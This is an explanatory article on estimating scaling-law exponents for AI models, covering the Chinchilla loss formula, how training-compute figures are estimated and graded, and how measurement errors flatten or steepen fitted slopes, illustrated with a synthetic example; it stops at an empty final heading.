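# Estimating scaling-law exponents from noisy, revised and nonstationary data

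## Scaling exponents and how they are estimated

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. These are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run). Error falls as any of these increases, and the scaling exponent measures how fast. With a compute exponent of 0.15, one percent more compute removes about 0.15 percent of the error that training can remove. Long-range forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on this exponent because they extend a fitted curve to training runs far larger than any in the data.

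In 2001, Banko and Brill found that errors on a word-choice task fell as a power of the amount of data, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling. For today's language models, the usual starting point is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best split of a compute budget between model size and data. They used the result to build a model called Chinchilla, and researchers still call their formula the Chinchilla law.

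### Power laws, logarithms and elasticities

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For compute C and removable error R it reads

R = K × C^(−γ)

where K is a constant and γ (gamma) is the scaling exponent. Multiply C by ten and R shrinks by the same factor wherever you start. With γ = 0.15 that factor is 0.71. An exponential decline is different: there each equal *addition* of compute, and not each equal multiplication, would shrink the error by the same factor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted both shapes to its training runs. When the amount of data varied at a fixed model size, the mean squared error of the best power law was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the best exponential.

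Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log R = log K − γ × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −γ. (The convention here is to drop the minus sign and quote the exponent as a positive number.) Since a small change in a logarithm is a proportional change in the quantity itself, the slope is also what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing per one percent change in another. The percentage reading only works for small changes. Doubling compute at an exponent of 0.15 lowers R by 10 percent, not 15.

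### The loss formula

For a language model, the error is the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues model the loss as

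L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties add up to the excess loss, L − E, which is the R of the power law above.

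The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though other researchers dispute these values, including in the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16. The predicted loss is then 1.94, which is 0.25 above E.

The approximation C = 6ND connects this formula to compute. Kaplan and colleagues obtained it by counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two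 agreed to within 10 percent. Li and colleagues warn that it may fail for models with very long inputs, where the number of operations per token also grows with input length.

The compute exponent γ follows from α and β. The loss at each C is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so γ = αβ/(α+β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ ≈ 0.15.

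A theoretical argument gives a similar exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of current architectures fix α and β at one third each. The compute exponent would then be one sixth, or about 0.17, and they find that it agrees well with the Chinchilla runs and the separately trained Farseer models. It is less clear that one value holds for every model family. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models and often found dramatic differences between families in all five fitted parameters. Still, 0.15 is a realistic working value.

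The floor E makes it hard to read an exponent off a graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains that only the excess loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The raw loss follows a curve that flattens as it nears the floor, and its slope at any point equals γ times the share of the loss that is excess. With the Hoffmann numbers, that slope is about 0.08 for a model of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens and about 0.02 for Chinchilla, although γ is 0.15 in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law with no floor, which partly explains why their compute exponent was only 0.05.

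### Least squares, bias and sampling noise

Real data never lie exactly on a line, so a researcher has to choose the line that fits best. Least squares is the standard rule: choose the intercept and slope that make the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. Write x for log compute and y for log excess loss. A little calculus then gives

slope = covariance of x and y ÷ variance of x

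The variance of x is the average squared deviation of x from its mean. The covariance of x and y is the average product of their deviations from their respective means.

Suppose three models have log10 compute of 22, 23 and 24 and log10 excess loss of −0.30, −0.46 and −0.60. Their distances from the mean log10 compute are −1, 0 and 1. The products of these distances and the log10 excess losses sum to −0.30, and the squared distances sum to 2, so the slope is −0.30/2 = −0.15. The middle model is slightly off the fitted line but doesn't affect the slope because its log10 compute equals the mean, and models farther from the mean have more influence.

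The full formula, with its unknown floor, has no closed-form solution, so researchers estimate its five parameters numerically. Choshen and colleagues minimise squared errors in the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues use the logarithm of the loss and minimise the Huber loss, which gives less weight to outliers. But most problems with estimating an exponent are easiest to see in the simple ratio of covariance to variance. The slope shifts if either changes without a proportional change in the other. Noise in the compute figures shifts it by inflating the variance of x while leaving the covariance unchanged.

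A fitted slope can differ from the true value because of sampling noise or bias. Sampling noise arises because a different set of models would have given a slightly different slope, and the resulting error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of models. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates over many repeated samples. Some biases fade in large samples. An estimator is called consistent if it approaches the true value as data accumulate. The biases that matter most for scaling exponents make an estimator inconsistent, so more data of the same kind only brings it closer to the wrong value. For example, fitting a slope to raw loss from 10,000 training runs instead of 400 would give a very precise estimate of something other than γ.

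For the same reason, a narrow confidence interval is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The usual formulas for its width measure sampling noise and assume no bias.

### Controlled experiments and observational data

In a controlled experiment, one team trains all the models, varying their size and data while keeping the method fixed. The team knows N and D from its own records. The loss is still noisy, and Choshen and colleagues report that starting the same training run from different random values can change it by up to 4 percent. The main limitation is cost. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

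Observational data are figures on models that many developers released over several years. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Because different developers' losses are hard to compare, they measure performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They convert the score to log-odds, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, and regress it on the logarithm of compute, taken as 6ND. The advantage of observational data is that they include very large training runs. This dataset extends to GPT-4.5, at an estimated 10^27.6 operations, over a million times the largest fixed budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes.

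Developers change their methods from one model to the next, and later models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so a simple regression can overstate the effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues add separate terms for release period and developer to reduce this problem. For the large proprietary models, the only parameter and token counts they could find were outside estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as "subject to substantial uncertainty". Their qualitative findings held when they dropped those 16 models, which is reassuring about those models but is only weak evidence that the slope is precise.

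### A synthetic example

Nobody knows the true exponent for real models, so nobody can measure the error in an estimate. In an invented dataset, the true exponent is known. Suppose that models appear evenly over five years and have the following properties, with compute and excess loss both in base-10 logarithms, so that one unit is a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True exponent of excess loss on compute | 0.15 |
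| Growth of average compute | 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (about fourfold) |
| Spread of compute around that trend | standard deviation 0.5 |
| Total variance of true log10 compute | 1.0 |
| Error in recorded log10 compute | standard deviation 0.5 (a factor of about three) |
| Noise in log10 excess loss | standard deviation 0.05 (about 12 percent) |

The total variance has two sources. Dates spread evenly over five years have a variance of 25/12, or 2.08, and multiplying that by 0.6 squared gives 0.75 from the trend. The spread around the trend adds 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

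The error in recorded compute is classical, meaning it is unrelated to the true value. It therefore raises the variance of the recorded values to 1.25.

These values are close to real ones. Training compute has grown 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to its *Trends in AI*. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times the compute of the model at the 5th. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, that implies a standard deviation of 0.95 orders of magnitude, against 1.0 in the example. Errors in the records are also realistic. When developers do not report the details of a training run, Epoch AI may have to estimate its compute from assumptions about the hardware and how fully the run used it.

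With the true compute figures, least squares gives the right slope on average, because the covariance is −0.15 and the variance is 1.0. With 100 models, the slope's standard error is 0.05/√100 = 0.005, so about 95 percent of samples would give an exponent between 0.14 and 0.16.

### How much compute it takes to halve the excess loss

An error of a few hundredths in the exponent γ can substantially change the estimate of how much compute must grow to halve the excess loss. Under the power law, multiplying compute by k multiplies the excess loss by k^(−γ). Setting k^(−γ) = 1/2 gives k = 2^(1/γ).

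Halving the loss takes about 100 times as much compute if the scaling exponent is 0.15, about 320 times as much if it is 0.12, and about 10,000 times as much if it is 0.075. Noise in the compute records can turn a true 0.15 into either of the lower values, depending on how the researcher sets up the regression. The required factor is 2 raised to the power 1/exponent, so underestimating an exponent of 0.15 by one fifth more than triples the factor, and underestimating it by half squares the factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) does the same calculation for the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for raw loss and gets twenty doublings of compute, or a factor of about a million.

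If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and methods do not change, the halving is 3.3, 4.2 or 6.7 years away, depending on which of the three exponents is used.

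## How errors enter compute, data and performance figures

In the synthetic example, a typical compute record is wrong by a factor of about three. Whether real records are that inaccurate depends on where each figure came from. Some developers publish their total compute and others publish enough to calculate it, but outsiders have to guess the figure for many of the largest models.

### From training run to database

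Training compute is simplest to record when the developer discloses it. The start-up Inflection AI announced that it had used 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, and Epoch AI took the number from the announcement. If a developer gives only the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI applies C = 6ND and multiplies by the number of passes over the data. It prefers this method to working from hardware, according to *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its records.

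The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. Developers rarely report utilisation. For large runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 30 percent:

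2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations

A utilisation of 50 percent would have given 1.35 × 10^22. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI could calculate training compute both ways. Chip-hours gave 7.7 × 10^23 and 6ND gave 8.4 × 10^23, a gap of 9 percent. Few models are documented this well, so this is close to the best accuracy that outsiders can achieve.

The inputs to GPT-4's compute estimate are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the leak is right, an A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and the usual utilisation rates give a narrow range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's figure is 2.1 × 10^25.

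When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score, and takes the median over all benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

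Estimates from different groups can differ by much more. The dataset of Mertens and colleagues puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 operations, while Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, about one-sixtieth as much. The higher figure looks implausible because it is four times the largest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database in December 2026.

Compute figures also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final training run. If earlier experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, so the definition can reverse the order of two models.

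### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives most records one of three grades, each corresponding to a 90 percent confidence interval. If the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, their standard deviation is half the interval's width on that scale divided by 1.645.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation in log10 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way | 0.3 | Direct report, or only utilisation missing |
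| Likely | factor of 10 either way | 0.6 | Number format also unclear |
| Speculative | factor of 31 either way | 0.9 | Hardware and training time guessed |

The synthetic example, at 0.5, falls between Confident and Likely. The grades are coarse, so a total that the developer published gets the same grade as one based on a guess at utilisation, although the published total should be far more accurate. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, which would put its compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 operations. The grade also reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with a poor grade may still have an accurate compute figure. The table therefore probably overstates the error in compute for many models.

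### Missing figures

In December 2026, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's records, counted 1,102 notable models, about half of which lacked a compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Developers often disclose only some of the details needed to calculate compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*), but calculating compute from a chip count also requires the training time and utilisation.

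These gaps are systematic and leave the data thin at both ends of the compute range. Epoch AI staff explain in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute figures are scarcest for closed models, especially recent ones, and that they test small models less often. Epoch AI also notes in its projections of model numbers that small models are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation.

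The effect of missing models on a fitted slope depends on why they are missing. If models are missing only because of how much compute they used, the remaining points still scatter evenly around the same line. The estimate is then less precise but not biased, provided the relation is a straight line. Selection on performance is worse because it biases the slope. A model can qualify as notable through its training cost alone or by setting a new state of the art. Small models rarely qualify on cost, so those on the list tend to be unusually good for their size. The fitted slope is therefore too flat and understates how much compute improves performance.

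### Token counts and what they leave out

Because C = 6ND, an error in the token count produces an equal percentage error in compute. Such errors arise easily when training repeats data. If a developer says that its dataset has one trillion tokens but doesn't say that training went through it four times, an outsider who assumes a single pass will underestimate compute by a factor of four. When Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, it had the number of passes for only 22 percent of them.

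Even a correct token count gives little information about the text. Most leading developers do not publish their mixture of web pages, code and other sources, and some of the text may come from other models. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post, describes a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens that included material on knowledge and mathematics rephrased by a language model. A regression on D treats these rephrased tokens the same as any others. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem for compute, because the small model's total omits the compute used for the larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded distilled models when they related capability to compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

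The token count also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokeniser averages four characters per token and another five, the first produces 25 percent more tokens from the same text.

### Noise in losses and test scores

The choice of tokeniser also affects the loss, because longer tokens are harder to predict. If two models predict text equally well per character, a loss of 1.94 with four-character tokens is equivalent to a loss of 2.43 with five-character tokens. Measuring loss per character or per byte removes this difference, but it does not help if the developers used different test texts, since some kinds of text are more predictable than others.

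Choshen and colleagues report that loss varies by up to 4 percent between random starts. That percentage is of the raw loss. For a model like Chinchilla, with a raw loss of 1.94, a 4 percent variation is 0.08, or almost a third of the excess loss of 0.25.

Benchmark scores have sampling error because a test contains a limited number of questions. A model that can answer half of all questions of a given kind has an expected score of 50 percent on a 200-question test, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of mixed difficulty measure a wide range less precisely. Scores also depend on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation the model may use to answer. Developers may also bias scores by publishing only their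 best results or tuning their models to popular tests, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its capabilities index acknowledges.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100 percent. To follow progress for longer, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula is

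expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of the model (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where α_b is 0.21, but only 59 percent on WeirdML, where α_b is 0.08.

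The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown beforehand, so the fit estimates them together from a table of scores. This works because benchmarks share models. If several models were scored on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models scored on only one of them. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scores cannot fix the scale, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

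*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a new way of fitting the index that keeps the same formula. The new fit produces a probability distribution for each capability and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The published score is the mean of the distribution, with a 90 percent interval around it. The fit uses no information on compute or release dates, which is an advantage for research on scaling because the relation that researchers want to estimate is not built into the index.

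An index value is still an estimate, and some values are much less certain than others. In data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, before the change of method, the interval was 159 to 165 for Claude Opus 5 and 86 to 103 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They might, because under the index's formula, an expected score of 99.99 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 requires 11 more points of capability than one of 99.9 percent. New results can also shift the scores of older models, since all the scores are fitted jointly.

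Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, whereas the ECI uses each benchmark's average. Ho and colleagues note a drawback of using averages, which is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the answers are the same. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues work with individual questions, using 37,682 questions and 6,612 checkpoints saved during language-model training. Estimating each model-question pair separately would require M × N parameters for M models and N questions. With one ability per model and a few characteristics per question, the number grows only as M + N. They also replace right-or-wrong scores with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which carries more information. These methods give more reliable scaling estimates from a limited number of test questions.

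Both approaches still summarise a model in one number, which can hide its strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index values predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each model four scores, including one for scientific knowledge and one for acting as an agent. The slope of the ECI on log compute is also not comparable with the 0.15 for excess loss, because it is measured in index points per order of magnitude of compute, not as a percentage change in error.

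### Kinds of error

An error's effect on the fitted slope depends less on its size than on what it is related to. The leaked chip count for GPT-4 plausibly contains classical error, like that in the synthetic example, because a source may have remembered too many or too few chips regardless of the real number. Classical error in compute flattens the slope, while in performance figures it only adds scatter around the line.

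Berkson error is unrelated to the recorded value but related to the true one. Suppose a researcher knows the chip-hours of every run and assumes 40 percent utilisation for all of them. True utilisation varies between 30 and 50 percent, so true compute varies around the recorded value. If utilisation is unrelated to the size of the run, a regression on recorded compute still gives the right slope on average, because runs with ten times the recorded compute have on average ten times the true compute.

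A multiplicative error multiplies the true value by some factor instead of adding an amount to it. For example, Epoch AI could not tell which number format the developers of MedBERT, a medical model, had used, and this uncertainty alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Taking logarithms turns the factor into an added error, which may be classical or Berkson. Errors that average zero in logs need not cancel on the original scale. In the synthetic example, where the log errors average zero, average recorded compute is 1.9 times the true average if those errors are normally distributed.

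Some errors affect all of one developer's models. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Claude Opus 4 starting from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was itself inferred from benchmarks. If the Sonnet estimate is too high, the Opus estimate probably is too. Adding more Claude models does not average out this error, and a confidence interval that treats their errors as independent will be too narrow. A separate term for each developer, like the one Mertens and colleagues use, absorbs the part of the error that all its models share.

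The most troublesome errors are correlated with performance, for example when someone guesses a model's compute from how good it seems. Suppose an analyst assumes an exponent of 0.10 and gives each undisclosed model the compute that would explain its performance. These models then lie exactly on a line with that exponent, so a regression on them will return 0.10 even if the true exponent is 0.15. A model that did well because of better methods is recorded as having used more compute. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude benchmark-based estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and it labels those estimates. The labels may not identify every estimate influenced by performance. For Inflection-2.5, the developer's statement that it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute implied 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch AI raised this to 10^25, partly because the model outperformed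 Inflection-2.

The standard corrections assume that the error in log compute is classical, has a known variance and is independent across models. Multiplicative errors can meet these assumptions after taking logs. Berkson errors do not, and correcting them as if they were classical makes an unbiased slope too steep. Errors shared across models require at least wider confidence intervals. If a model's compute was guessed from its performance, the usual formulas do not apply, and it is safer to drop the model or find an independent estimate of its compute.

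## Why noisy compute figures flatten the fitted slope

Models with overestimated compute are concentrated at the high end of recorded compute, and their losses are higher than expected for the compute recorded. Models with underestimated compute are concentrated at the low end, and their losses are lower than expected. Both groups flatten the fitted line, an effect called attenuation. In the synthetic example, a model with ten times the typical recorded compute has, on average, only about 6.3 times the typical true compute.

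### The attenuation formula

Write x for a model's true log compute, u for the error in its record, and w = x + u for the recorded value. Log excess loss is y = a − γx + e, where a is a constant and e covers everything else that affects the recorded loss, including noise. The fitted slope is cov(w, y) / var(w), and the covariance expands to

cov(w, y) = −γ var(x) − γ cov(u, x) + cov(x, e) + cov(u, e)

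If the error is classical, u is unrelated to both x and e, so cov(u, x) and cov(u, e) are zero. The term cov(x, e) is also zero, provided that models with more compute do not differ systematically in other ways. That leaves −γ var(x), which is what perfect records would give. The variance does change:

var(w) = var(x) + var(u)

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

slope = −γ × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

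The fraction is the reliability ratio, λ (lambda), which is the share of the variance in the recorded values that is true variation. In the synthetic example, λ is 1.0/1.25 = 0.8, so a true exponent of 0.15 is estimated as 0.12.

The number of models does not appear in the formula. With 100 models, about 95 percent of samples would give an exponent between 0.105 and 0.135. With 10,000 models, that range would narrow to 0.1185–0.1215.

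The flatter slope, 0.12, gives the best linear prediction of a model's loss from an equally noisy compute record, because it allows for the error in the record. But forecasters usually want to know how loss changes when true compute rises tenfold, and that requires a slope of 0.15.

Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, traces work on mismeasured variables back to Adcock in 1878, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described attenuation under that name in 1904. Hausman called it the "Iron Law of Econometrics": estimates are usually smaller than expected. He cites a review of studies on how much schooling raises earnings, in which the downward bias was often 25 to 33 percent, compared with 20 percent in the synthetic example.

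### Controlling for release date

Researchers often add the release date to the regression to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. The coefficient on compute then depends only on differences between models of the same date, which makes attenuation worse. In the synthetic example, the upward trend supplies 0.75 of the true variance of 1.0. Controlling for the date removes that share and leaves only the 0.25 that comes from spread around the trend. The error variance is also 0.25, and all of it remains because the errors are unrelated to the date. Sørensen (2025) points out in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error* that subtracting the part of a variable explained by controls measured without error leaves the variable's own measurement error in place. The reliability ratio therefore falls to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the fitted exponent to 0.075.

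A general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let V be the variance of recorded log compute, and R² the share of it that the controls explain. The controls leave (1 − R²)V, of which (1 − λ)V is error. The true variation left is the difference, (λ − R²)V, so the reliability ratio with controls is

λ_c = (λ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here R² is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so the formula gives (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, as before. The formula assumes that the controls contain no error.

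In a review of methods in labour economics, Angrist and Krueger (1999) measured this effect on wages reported by both employees and their employers. Treating the employer's figure as correct, they estimated the reliability of the employee's figure at 0.77, falling to 0.66 once they controlled for education, experience and similar characteristics. The reliability of reported hours of work, which are only weakly related to those characteristics, hardly changed.

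The expected attenuation in AI data depends on the quality of the records. The table below uses the error sizes implied by Epoch AI's confidence grades and keeps the rest of the synthetic example unchanged.

| Grade of all records | Reliability ratio | Fitted exponent | Reliability ratio with date | Fitted exponent with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.92 | 0.138 | 0.74 | 0.110 |
| Likely | 0.74 | 0.110 | 0.41 | 0.061 |
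| Speculative | 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.24 | 0.035 |

Adding a date control to a dataset of Confident records therefore flattens the slope as much as downgrading the records to Likely would without the control. The size of this effect also depends on how much of the variation in compute comes from its trend over time. The data of Mertens and colleagues cover only about two and a half years and include models of very different sizes. If average compute in their data grew at the example's rate, the date would explain only about a fifth of the variance in compute. With errors as large as those in Confident records, adding the date control would lower the reliability ratio from 0.90 to 0.88, a negligible drop.

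The developer terms that Mertens and colleagues use could reduce or increase attenuation, because they remove true differences in compute between developers along with the shared errors. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, analyzed the same trade-off for repeated observations of the same units. Their formulas imply that attenuation increases if the true values are more alike within a group than the errors are. That seems likely for a developer that only trains very large models, unless the compute estimates for those models all rely on the same guess.

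When the regression includes the date, the coefficient on time absorbs part of the effect that the compute coefficient loses, and this looks like algorithmic progress. Leaving the date out is not a good solution, because the slope would then include the effect of better methods.

### Other kinds of error

Noise in the outcome does much less harm. If the recorded log excess loss is y + v, where v is unrelated to compute, the covariance with compute does not change, and the formula for the slope does not include the variance of the outcome. With true compute figures and 100 models, raising the noise in log excess loss from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the standard error of the slope from 0.005 to 0.010, but the estimates still average 0.15.

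An outcome error related to compute changes the slope. By Angrist and Krueger's rule, the bias equals the slope from a regression of the outcome error on the input. For example, suppose a researcher sets the floor E 0.05 too low. Every model's excess loss is then 0.05 too high, which is 5 percent for a small model with an excess loss of 1.0 but 20 percent for a model like Chinchilla, with an excess loss of 0.25. The slope flattens because the percentage error is greater for large models.

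*Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) describes a similar problem in macroeconomic data, where an error in the outcome can remove true variation instead of adding noise. A capability index could have this fault, because a Bayesian estimate of a model's capability tends to stay close to the starting assumption when the model has few test results. If that pulled every score one tenth of the way towards the average, the slope on log compute would fall by a tenth.

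The same algebra explains why Berkson error leaves the slope alone. True log compute is then x = w + v, where v is unrelated to w. Substituting this into the equation for the loss gives

y = a − γw + (e − γv)

The bracket is a noisier version of e and is unrelated to w, so least squares still gives −γ on average. If v has a standard deviation of 0.5, the scatter around the line grows from 0.05 to 0.09. Angrist and Krueger give a common example from economics, where replacing an individual's wage with the industry average causes no such bias in a regression with one input.

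That protection can easily fail. Suppose a researcher fills in missing compute figures with each developer's average over all years. Later models will mostly have used more compute than that average, so the error is related to the release date, and adding the date as a control can bias the compute coefficient. A curved relation is also a problem. If a test score levels off near 100 percent, the average score of models with different true compute differs from the score of a model with average compute.

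Errors can even make the slope too steep. If cov(u, e) is not zero, the fitted exponent becomes

[γ var(x) − cov(u, e)] / [var(x) + var(u)]

A model that does better than its true compute predicts has a negative e. If analysts tend to overestimate the compute of such models, cov(u, e) is negative and the fitted exponent rises. It exceeds the true value when −cov(u, e) is greater than γ var(u), which is 0.0375 in the synthetic example. The loss in that example has too little scatter for this to happen, and even a perfect negative correlation between u and e would raise the fitted exponent only from 0.12 to 0.14. But developers' methods differ, so the scatter could well be three times as large. If e had a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8 with u, the fitted exponent would be 0.168.

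Sometimes the same error enters both sides of the regression. In Angrist and Krueger's example, a researcher regresses hours of work on hourly pay, having calculated hourly pay by dividing earnings by those same hours. Tokenisers create a similar link because they affect both the token count and the loss, and differences between them steepen the slope on data. The effect is probably tiny. It adds less than one percent to an exponent of 0.28 if the standard deviation is about 12 percent for token length and an order of magnitude for the amount of data.

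### Two noisy inputs

A researcher may want separate coefficients for parameters (N) and data (D), and both counts can be wrong. Suppose that raising either log N or log D by one unit lowers log excess loss by 0.15. Since C = 6ND, raising log compute by one unit also lowers it by 0.15. Let the true log N and log D each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, since developers usually train larger models on more data. Any noisy count has an error with a variance of 0.25.

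| Case | Parameters: true | Parameters: fitted | Data: true | Data: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only data noisy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Both noisy | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Both noisy, unequal effects | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the parameter counts have no error, but their coefficient is still off by a third. Because N and D rise together, a model's parameter count carries information about its true amount of data that is missing from the noisy token count. The coefficient on parameters therefore includes part of the effect of data. In the last row, the parameter counts are noisy too, but their coefficient still nearly doubles because it gains more from the effect of data than it loses to attenuation.

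These numbers come from a matrix version of the attenuation formula. If V is the covariance matrix of the true inputs, Σ that of the errors, and b the list of true coefficients, the fitted coefficients tend to (V + Σ)⁻¹Vb. In *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, Abel (2018) splits the result into two effects, both of which get stronger as the correlation between the true inputs rises. The first shrinks all the coefficients by a common factor, which equals one if at least one input is free of error. The second is "weight shifting" from noisy inputs to those correlated with them. This is more useful than the verdict Abel quotes from William Greene's econometrics textbook, that with several noisy variables "there is very little that can be said". But the formula requires the error variances, and without them the direction of the bias on any one coefficient is uncertain.

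Measurement error can also make an irrelevant variable look important by shifting weight to it from a mismeasured one. Under one theory of corporate investment, a firm's cash flow should not matter once the regression includes the ratio of the firm's market value to the replacement cost of its capital. Studies repeatedly find that cash flow does matter, and Abel attributes this to error in the measured ratio. In AI data, noisy compute figures could likewise give a developer's budget a nonzero coefficient, even if money improved models only by buying compute.

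In the extreme case, the true inputs are perfectly correlated. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recipe, which ties both N and D to compute, come close to this. With error variances of 0.05 for parameters and 0.25 for data, and otherwise the same set-up, the fitted coefficients are then 0.24 and 0.05. They would be the same for any pair of true coefficients that add up to 0.30, since only the errors determine how the total is divided. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch warned of this in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934). He called such results "fictitious determinateness created by random errors" and thought that a substantial part of then-recent regression work on economic data was nonsense because of them.

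If the two effects are equal, adding the logs and using compute as a single input is safer, because classical error can then only flatten the slope.

### Regressing both ways

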